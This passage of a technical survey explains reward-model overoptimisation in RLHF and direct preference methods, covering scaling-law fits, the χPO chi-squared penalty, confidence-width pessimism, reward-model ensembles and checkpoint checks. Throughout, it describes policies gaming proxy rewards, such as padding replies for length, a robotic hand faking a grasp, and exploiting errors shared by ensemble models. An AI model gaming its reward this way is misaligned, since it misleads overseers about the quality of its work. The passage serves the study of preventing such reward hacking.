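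best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight. A higher α means a faster early gain, and a higher β means an earlier decline.

The peak is where the slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per prompt. By these formulas, the whole gain has disappeared at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

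Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend on their training settings.

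"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be carried over to another. Policy size had less effect on this limit. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

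Because the gold model defines quality in this experiment, the results don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite an example of such a gap, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, so extra data brought steadily smaller returns. A plain logarithm fit almost as well. Their theory, which treats rewards as normally distributed, gives an upper limit:

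gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The theory suggests letting K grow with log(pM), so ten times as much data would justify an increase of only about 2.3 in K. Since nobody knows p, the theory can guide how fast to raise K but can't provide its starting value. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled replies and did not train a policy.

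### The same curve without a reward model

DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model to overoptimise, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the data set.

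As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same penalty strength, and its largest model showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately.

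Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of KL divergence, the shape they used for best-of-n, fit about equally well. The data therefore support the conclusion that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but don't establish which formula is right. With 256 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. Seeing the same rise and fall across methods and model sizes is better evidence than any single curve.

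For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to summary quality. IPO's accuracy was weakly related to quality, but only because larger models did better on both. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) likewise recommends choosing checkpoints by a measure other than loss.

Some of the decline was related to length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's implicit reward was explained by the length of its summaries alone. Length explained more of this variation in smaller models and in models trained with a tighter KL limit. They suggest that a model with limited room to change relies more on simple features. Adding a length penalty did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

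### Evidence from larger and newer models

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in Yi-34B. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes over the data) and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss did not select the best checkpoint. The win rates peaked much later than a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so that figure is not a general rule. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for another DPO-type method on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B as the method filtered out more of the training data.

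Reward-model size still matters at this scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. Scores rose mainly because replies got longer when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable and produced a policy that did better on a benchmark that corrects for style. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which uses fixed pairs of replies, did not always predict how good a policy it would train.

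Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the same gap between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for stories, then trained smaller judges on its labels. The smaller judges then chose between newly generated pairs of stories to train policies with online DPO. Judges that wrote out their reasoning matched the gold judge more often on existing stories, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold judge. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

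Under the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, but they measured the peak by KL divergence, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

The ranking of the judges is uncertain. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained by direct-answer judges in only 42 pairs. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line, which a win rate based on one story at a time would not reveal.

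### What causes the decline?

Distribution shift, flawed labels and ordinary overfitting can each make quality rise and then fall. Flawed labels can't explain the fall in gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gold model that defined quality also supplied the labels.

Simple noise doesn't explain the fall either. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the gold score and the error have equal variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then expected to score 2 points above average on the gold score. Harder selection would therefore still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must get worse among the replies the policy moves towards, or extreme errors must be much more common than in a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues think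 the first explanation accounts for most of the decline. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that when a proxy is wrong only about the highest-scoring replies, the win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. Such replies are usually rare in the training data, so this is partly the coverage problem familiar from offline reinforcement learning. Fitting the comparisons better may not solve it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the difference between learned and gold rewards can grow without limit even when the preference loss is as low as possible.

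Memorising repeated examples can't explain the earliest declines in Rafailov and colleagues' runs, which began before the models had seen any pair twice. Memorisation may have contributed to the later declines that Barla and colleagues observed over several epochs. Declines under DPO may also occur because its loss leaves the probabilities of unseen replies undetermined.

Random labelling errors seem less harmful than a consistent bias among raters, which would not average out. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the gain still grew with data in roughly the same way.

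A developer can distinguish the three causes by collecting a few hundred new judgements. The table shows the results each cause would produce if it acted alone. Accuracy is how often the reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, gives the higher score to the reply that raters prefer.

| Test | Overfitting | Distribution shift | Flawed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original log | Low | High | High |
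| Accuracy on the current policy's replies, with the same kind of raters | Low | Low | High |
| Experts' agreement with the original labels | High | High | Low |

### Checks during training

Since the best checkpoint may come early, it is worth saving about ten during the first pass over the data. The developer can then have each one answer the same held-out prompts and record several measures:

- **Win rate against the starting model.** The judge should not have supplied any training labels and should preferably come from a different model family.
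- **KL divergence from the reference model.** The estimate has to come from the policy's own new replies, not from logged ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* tests each model with two replies to each of 512 prompts, which would also be a reasonable sample here.
- **Length.** A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both replies were equally long. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports that training raised this figure from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o, and recommends measuring reply length directly as well.
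- **Log-probability of held-out preferred and rejected replies.** In DPO, a fall for preferred replies is a warning sign mainly when the win rate falls too.
- **Repetition.** Counting shared opening lines would have exposed the problem in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

A reward that keeps rising while the independent win rate stays flat suggests overoptimisation. So does an improvement in win rate that disappears after controlling for length.

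*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for stopping training after a clear decline in true reward. It proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, so a fall that follows a rise would not reverse. The proof covers sampling methods such as best-of-n. For a training run, a single peak is only an assumption, so it is safer to stop only after two successive checkpoints fall below the best one by more than the margin of error.

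Choosing the best checkpoint also reintroduces the optimiser's curse. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested on a separate set of 256 prompts, the highest measured win rate will be about 4.8 points above the true one. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its win rate.

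## Penalising departure from the data: KL and chi-squared

Tests reveal overoptimisation only after it has happened. The usual safeguard during training is a KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment it added little beyond what early stopping would have achieved. Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is the wrong way to measure departure from the reference model. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a reply's probability rises far above its probability under the reference model, and they prove that penalising it can provide the pessimism that a KL penalty lacks. Their method, χPO, changes one term of the DPO loss.

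### How far a reply's probability can rise

For a given reply, let z be its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model. KL divergence averages log z, whereas chi-squared divergence uses z itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (E[z] − 1) / 2, with replies drawn from π

If the reference model wrote the logged replies, E[z] is the coverage coefficient C, so a chi-squared penalty directly penalises poor coverage. A KL penalty can stay close to zero even when coverage is poor. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a reply that the reference model gives one time in a million. Its KL divergence is only 0.08, but its coverage coefficient is about 101.

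The two penalties also lead to very different optimal policies. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a reply can become up to e^(1/β) times as likely as before, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that when the penalty combines chi-squared and KL divergence, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11 times at the same β.

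Suppose a reward model wrongly scores 1,000 rare replies as 1 and everything else as 0. Each rare reply has a reference probability of one in a million, so together they make up 0.1% of the reference model's output. At β = 0.1, the best KL-penalised policy produces one of these replies 96% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the combined penalty.

A developer could make the KL penalty equally strict by raising β, but that would also limit improvements that the data support well. The combined penalty mainly restricts large increases in a reply's probability, and it still lets a bad reply's probability fall by a factor exponential in 1/β, as KL does.

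The limit is severe for long replies because it applies to the whole reply, regardless of length. At β = 0.05, a KL penalty allows a 200-token reply to gain up to about 10% per token in probability, while the combined penalty allows about 1.5%.

### From DPO to χPO

χPO starts from an objective with both penalties:

maximise E[reward] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. The chi-squared penalty contributes z to this condition and the KL penalty contributes log z, so for every reply

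reward = β · (z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

As in DPO, the prompt term cancels in a comparison, which leaves this loss for a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l:

loss = −log σ(β · (z_w + log z_w) − β · (z_l + log z_l))

DPO has log z where χPO has z + log z. χPO needs the logarithm because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some replies a probability of exactly 0. The condition above fails for those replies, since their probability can't fall further. The slope of log z grows without limit near 0, which keeps every probability positive. The weight on the logarithm matters little, since Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any γ between 0 and 1.

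A DPO implementation already computes log z, so the only code change is to exponentiate it and add the result. The exponential can be very large. For example, if a 200-token reply has become 17,000 times as likely, its implicit reward at β = 0.05 is over 850. Huang and colleagues therefore clip the difference between the two replies' implicit rewards at plus or minus twice the largest possible true reward.

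The same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. Near the start of training, when z is close to 1, z + log z changes twice as fast as log z, so χPO behaves like DPO with β doubled. Once a reply has become ten times as likely, z + log z changes 11 times as fast as log z.

The new loss still depends only on the two compared replies. In the earlier example of unseen probability, policy A moved probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one, while policy B lowered the probability of both and put 93% on uncompared replies. At β = 0.1, χPO's loss is 0.634 for A and 0.621 for B, so B has the lower loss, as it does under DPO. The theory handles this case by assuming that the reference model generated the logged replies. Uncompared replies made up half of the reference model's output in that example, so a reasonably large log would include many of them.

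### How the guarantee works

The proof follows reward errors from the logged replies to the new policy's replies, then shows that the penalty offsets them.

Let ε be the typical error in the learned reward difference between two logged replies (the root mean square). It shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For any other policy, the average error in the reward difference between one of its replies and one of the reference model's is at most

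√C · ε

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because averaging over the policy's replies instead of the reference model's multiplies each error by z. With ε = 0.05, a policy with C = 4 has an average error of at most 0.10. For the policy that moved 1% of its probability to a one-in-a-million reply, the limit is 0.50, half the range of rewards.

Like a DPO-trained policy, the χPO policy is the best possible one for its own implicit reward after subtracting the penalties. Its implicit reward may overstate its quality by up to √C · ε, but the chi-squared penalty subtracts about βC/2. The difference has a maximum:

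√C · ε − βC/2 ≤ ε² / (2β)

With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.125, and the left-hand side reaches it at C = 25. At C = 400, the possible error is 1 but the penalty is about 2, so such a policy gains nothing from the error. A KL penalty gives no such protection, because it would be less than 0.001 for the 1% policy, whose possible error is 0.50.

Comparing the χPO policy with any other policy, whose coverage coefficient is C*, gives a shortfall in true reward of at most about

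√C* · ε + β · C* + ε²/β

The middle term is the part of the shortfall caused by penalising a good policy, and the last is the remaining effect of overestimation. Setting β to ε/√C* makes all three terms equal, so the shortfall is on the order of √(C*/n). Pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning have this same guarantee, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on whichever policy the data covers worst, among all those the network could represent.

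The best β depends on C*, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every comparison policy, but the shortfall then grows with C* instead of its square root. If C* is 100, the same guarantee needs 100 times as much data as it would with the best β. Huang and colleagues prove that a single β avoids this worse scaling when the policies come from a family of reward functions containing the true one. That β depends on the true rewards, and they know of no way to find it from the log. In practice, a developer has to train with several values of β and have someone judge fresh replies.

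The guarantee also requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the family of policies contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and that differences in implicit reward stay within a fixed range. The bound includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of true rewards, because raters who almost always agree reveal little about how much better the preferred reply is. This factor is 7.4 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. C measures coverage of whole replies and does not reflect how a network generalises between similar ones. A policy that makes typical 200-token replies 17,000 times as likely has a C of about that size, so the bound guarantees little for it, even if most of the change is harmless rewording.

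### An example with four replies

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible replies. The log holds n comparisons between replies drawn from the reference model. With n = 10, two of the replies have a probability of 5% each, and there is a 12% chance that neither appears in any comparison. Training then has no data on which of the two is good, and it may fit a reward function that swaps their rewards. The table shows the results at β = 0.1.

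| Reply | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Useless | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

Both methods use the same wrong rewards. DPO's average true reward is 0.03 and χPO's is 0.36, while always giving the baseline reply would earn 0.50. DPO also cuts the probability of the baseline reply, the best one in the log, from 50% to 6%. Extrapolation to unseen replies is therefore another reason preferred replies can lose probability during DPO training.

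Using the same β for each method exaggerates the difference between them. The results are closer when each method uses the β that minimises its own shortfall against the baseline reply, even though the rewards are still wrong.

| Comparisons (n) | DPO's smallest shortfall | χPO's smallest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

At n = 10, DPO does best with β at about 0.56 and χPO with β at about 0.14. The higher β keeps DPO from putting more than 15% on the bad reply, but it also leaves 20% on the useless one, which the fitted reward correctly scores at 0. χPO puts 20% on the bad reply and 6% on the useless one. As n grows, the ratio between the two shortfalls rises from 1.3 to about 10, although the absolute gap widens and then narrows. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case where DPO improves exponentially more slowly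 than χPO at any β, and DPO with an added supervised term also fails.

The example assumes that training picks the wrong reward function. If it picked the right one at β = 0.1, DPO would earn 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. If both were equally likely to be picked, DPO would average 0.50 and χPO 0.49. Pessimism here prevents the worst outcome without improving the average. It should help the average more in real text, where most rare replies are probably worse than ordinary ones, so an overrated rare reply is usually bad.

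### Tests with language models

Huang and colleagues compared the methods by training the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to judge each model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
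| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

With the usual settings (β = 0.05 and one epoch), the methods are indistinguishable, but χPO tolerates poor settings better than DPO. In a two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then got worse, while χPO improved steadily and levelled off. The stopping point is therefore less critical with χPO, which is useful when fresh judgements are scarce.

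Part of the gap comes from comparing the methods at the same β, which penalises departure more heavily in χPO than in DPO. χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, but DPO's would also have stayed closer with a larger β. Measuring how much the shape of the penalty matters would require comparing each method at its own best β and stopping point. χPO's win rate also declined with further training, falling by 8.5 points between one epoch and four at β = 0.05. The cause may be memorisation of repeated examples, which the theory of coverage does not address.

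Two other groups have tested χPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* used the same summarisation task, with β = 0.01 and a gold reward model as the judge, and found that χPO was the only earlier method that did not overoptimise. This supports the main claim with a different judge.

Barla and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose replies come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, so the assumption that the reference model wrote them is false. χPO's best epoch won 70.7% of comparisons with the starting model for Llama 3 8B and 82.8% for Mistral 7B. DPO with a supervised term reached 69.7% and 72.4%, and their own method, which combines several DPO-trained policies pessimistically, reached 76.1% and 87.2%. These figures measure only peak quality, not how well each method holds up afterwards.

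Barla and colleagues also show how χPO can fail when the logged data comes from a source other than the reference model. In a small simulation with three replies, the best one makes up 93% of the logged data, but the reference model gives it a probability of only 0.025%. χPO uses the reference model's probability to measure how much evidence there is for each reply, so it treats the reply with the most data as the most uncertain. The simulation sets β to 0.001, and the best reply's average reward is 0.5 higher than the others'. If we treat those averages as fixed rewards that training learns perfectly, χPO's optimal policy still gives the best reply only about 12% of the time. When the reference model's probabilities matched the data, χPO beat DPO.

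A developer with another model's logs could first fine-tune the reference model on all the logged replies, preferred and rejected, to bring its probabilities closer to the behaviour policy's. The match will be imperfect, and the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to preference labels that are corrupted or randomised for privacy.

### Faster rates under a KL penalty

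Several recent papers prove that the shortfall of KL-regularised offline learning, measured on the regularised objective (reward minus the KL penalty), can shrink as 1/n, faster than χPO's 1/√n. Some of them use no pessimism. These faster rates do not apply to true reward, so they do not refute the case against KL divergence.

A small example shows how the loss in reward differs from the loss on the regularised objective. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability, one reply's reward is higher by 0.1, and β is 0.1. The best KL-penalised policy gives the better reply 73.1% of the time. If the learned reward difference is 0.08 instead of 0.1, the trained policy gives it 69.0% of the time. The policy then loses 0.0041 in reward but only 0.0004 on the regularised objective, because it stays closer to the reference model and so has a smaller KL penalty. Halving the error in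 the reward difference takes about four times as much data, and it halves the loss in reward and reduces the loss on the regularised objective to a quarter.

Neither loss measures how far a policy falls short of the highest possible reward. A policy that always gave the better reply would earn 0.027 more reward than the best penalised policy, and more data can't close that gap unless β also falls.

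Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, work out how much data a method needs under each penalty. With a KL penalty, a pessimistic method can come within s of the best penalised score with a number of samples proportional to 1/(βs), if the data cover the best penalised policy. They prove that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable. With a chi-squared penalty, a method can achieve the same rate without pessimism or any condition on coverage, because the penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the reference model.

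In simulations, the shortfall depended on how well the data covered good actions under a KL penalty, but hardly at all under a chi-squared penalty. The pattern was similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where the difference between two behaviour policies vanished faster under chi-squared.

Coverage matters again when we measure true reward. For a learned policy's true reward to come within s of that of a good policy with coverage coefficient C, the chi-squared penalty on the good policy, about βC/2, must be no larger than about s, so β must be on the order of s/C. Substituting this into 1/(βs) gives C/s², which is χPO's rate. The two results are therefore consistent, and the 1/(βs) rate appears not to depend on coverage because the score includes the penalty. Zhao and colleagues note that learning to maximise reward without the penalty takes at least on the order of 1/s² samples.

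Without pessimism, a KL penalty gives much weaker protection. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises known results in which a method that uses its reward estimates unadjusted reaches the fast rate either when the data cover every policy or with an extra factor exponential in 1/β. If that factor is e^(1/β), it is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The same exponential limits how far a reply's probability can rise under a KL penalty.

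Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study a game in which two policies each propose a reply and the payoff is the chance of being preferred. Both policies pay a KL penalty. The method fits the payoffs to logged comparisons by least squares and computes the equilibrium, at which neither policy can improve by changing alone. In the proof, errors in the learned policies' payoffs against each other cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Only errors in matches between an equilibrium policy and an arbitrary opponent remain. The resulting bound is proportional to

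(1/β + 1/β³) · C / n

where C measures coverage of all those matches. At β = 0.1, the first factor is 1,010, and 1,010/n falls below 1/√n only when n exceeds about a million. This bound, too, concerns the regularised game. If β had to shrink in proportion to the target error s, as it does for true reward, the bound would require about 1/s⁴ comparisons, which is worse than the older rate. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

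For tasks with several steps, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives a direct comparison between trusting the estimates and lowering them. The setting resembles a conversation, because the next state depends partly on chance, as it would on a user's reply. Liu proves that every method needs a number of samples that grows at least as

1 / (s · max(s, β))

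for problems of a given size, length and coverage. The fast rate therefore applies only when the target error s is smaller than β. But the penalty lowers a good policy's score by β times its KL divergence, which exceeds β for any policy more than 1 nat from the reference model. At the precision where the fast rate begins, the penalty may already matter more than the errors in estimation.

Liu also constructs a case in which one state has very many actions that rarely appear in the log. When β is small compared with the total reward available, a method that uses its estimates unadjusted can lose a constant fraction of that reward, even though the data cover the best penalised policy well. A version that subtracts a margin from each action's estimate, based on how often the action appears in the log, avoids a loss of this size. This is the same danger as the 1,000 overrated replies, and it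 arises at every prompt for a language model. The newer theory supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that a KL penalty at the usual small values of β does not replace pessimism.

### Preferences that no score can explain

All the guarantees for χPO so far assume that each reply has a score and that people more often prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. Without scores there may be no best reply, since people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual goal is then a minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that offline data that cover a minimax winner well may still not be enough to find one.

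Suppose the log contains only replies A and B, in equal numbers, and raters split evenly between them. A third reply, C, never appears. In one world, A beats C two-thirds of the time and C always beats B, so always giving A is a minimax winner. In another, A and B swap roles, so always giving B is a minimax winner. In both worlds, the winner has a coverage coefficient of 2 and the logs look the same.

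No policy is safe in both worlds. A policy that always gives A always loses to C in the second world. The best compromise gives C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, but some rival still beats it 58% of the time. More comparisons of A and B would not help. The Bradley-Terry model rules out both worlds, because an even split between A and B means that they have equal scores and therefore equal chances of beating C.

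Huang and colleagues' theorem applies to every algorithm and any number of comparisons. In one of the two possible worlds they consider, some rival policy beats the trained policy at least 53% of the time on average, even though the data cover a minimax winner with a coefficient of at most 2. Neither pessimism nor a different divergence can avoid this, because the data lack the necessary information.

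They also give a positive result under a stronger condition. An iterative version of χPO first fits a model of which response beats which, then improves the policy over many rounds against its own current version. The combined penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. The method finds an approximate minimax winner if, for every policy it might produce, the data cover some opposing policy that does nearly as well against it as the strongest one would. In the example, the log would have to include C.

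## Allowing for errors in the learned reward

χPO limits the damage from a wrong reward by restricting how far the policy can move. Other methods change the reward itself, lowering it wherever the comparisons leave it uncertain. This works for errors that come from scarce data, but it does not work when the judgements are consistently biased.

Suppose that careful readers would prefer a short reply to a long one 60% of the time. If raters mislabel a random 25% of comparisons, the short reply still wins 55% of them, so with enough data the reward model will correctly score it higher. If raters instead pick the longer reply without reading in 25% of comparisons, the short reply wins only 45%, and more data of the same kind will make the reward model more likely to wrongly score the long reply higher.

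### Subtracting a confidence width

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply the standard pessimism of offline reinforcement learning to preference data. They assume that the reward is linear. A fixed list of d numbers, called features, describes each prompt and reply, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features could be the outputs of the layer just before the last. Fitting the comparisons gives estimated weights θ, and the pessimistic value of a policy is

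θ · x − c · √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here x is the average feature vector of the policy's replies minus a fixed reference vector. The matrix Σ summarises how the features of the two replies differed in the logged comparisons, and c shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n comparisons. The second term, the confidence width, is small when the log contains many comparisons whose two replies differ in the same way as the policy's replies differ from the reference. The method needs a reference because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

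In the simplest case, each reply has its own feature. Suppose raters have compared reply A with reply B 100 times and reply C with B four times, and B is the reference. The widths for A and C are proportional to 1/√100 and 1/√4, say 0.1 and 0.5. If A's estimated reward is 0.6 above B's and C's is 0.9 above B's, subtracting the widths gives pessimistic scores of 0.5 and 0.4, so the policy chooses A even though C has the higher estimate.

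Zhu and colleagues prove that if the data cover a good policy, the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also construct a four-action problem in which a policy that maximizes the plain reward estimate has an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

The calculation needs a linear model because, with fixed features, a single matrix can summarise the information in the log about every possible reply. In a neural network, the features change during training, so no such matrix exists. For each candidate policy, a developer would have to search all the networks that fit the comparisons about equally well and find the one that gives the policy its lowest value. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and point to approximations such as conservative Q-learning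 and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. A developer could freeze a trained reward model and apply the formula to its last layer, but the width would then not include any error in the features.

The width also does not measure bias. With 10,000 comparisons, A's width would fall to 0.01 even if raters chose A over B only because A was longer.

### Ensembles of reward models

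An ensemble measures the width instead of calculating it from a formula. Several reward models learn from the same comparisons, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies each rule to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

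| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fools one model | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Fools all five | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean gives a higher score to the reply that only one model overrates than to the ordinary reply. The two cautious rules correct this, but all three rules give the highest score to the reply that every model overrates.

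Both cautious rules depend on how the scores are scaled. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so λ needs retuning. The minimum can fail because the Bradley-Terry model allows each reward model to add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. If one model's constant is very low, that model always supplies the minimum and the other four have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

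Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The five proxy reward models in each ensemble trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random.

With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model's by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under the minimum or variance rule, but it declined under the mean when the labels were noisy.

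Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The variance rule helped by keeping the policy away from replies that the reward models scored very differently. With noisy labels, the models' disagreement grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% under the variance rule. Four or five models were enough, since the fifth added little.

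These conditions suit an ensemble because random label errors affect each model somewhat differently, and the gold model's labels had no consistent bias relative to its own measure of quality.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each ranked the same 16 new summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time.

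This diversity made ensembles more useful. The table shows how often best-of-n summaries beat those of the starting model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble averaged five scores.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may make some of the same errors. Ratings from a separate judge, PaLM 2, also favoured ensembles but showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than the other rules, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any.

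Even separately pretrained models shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them:

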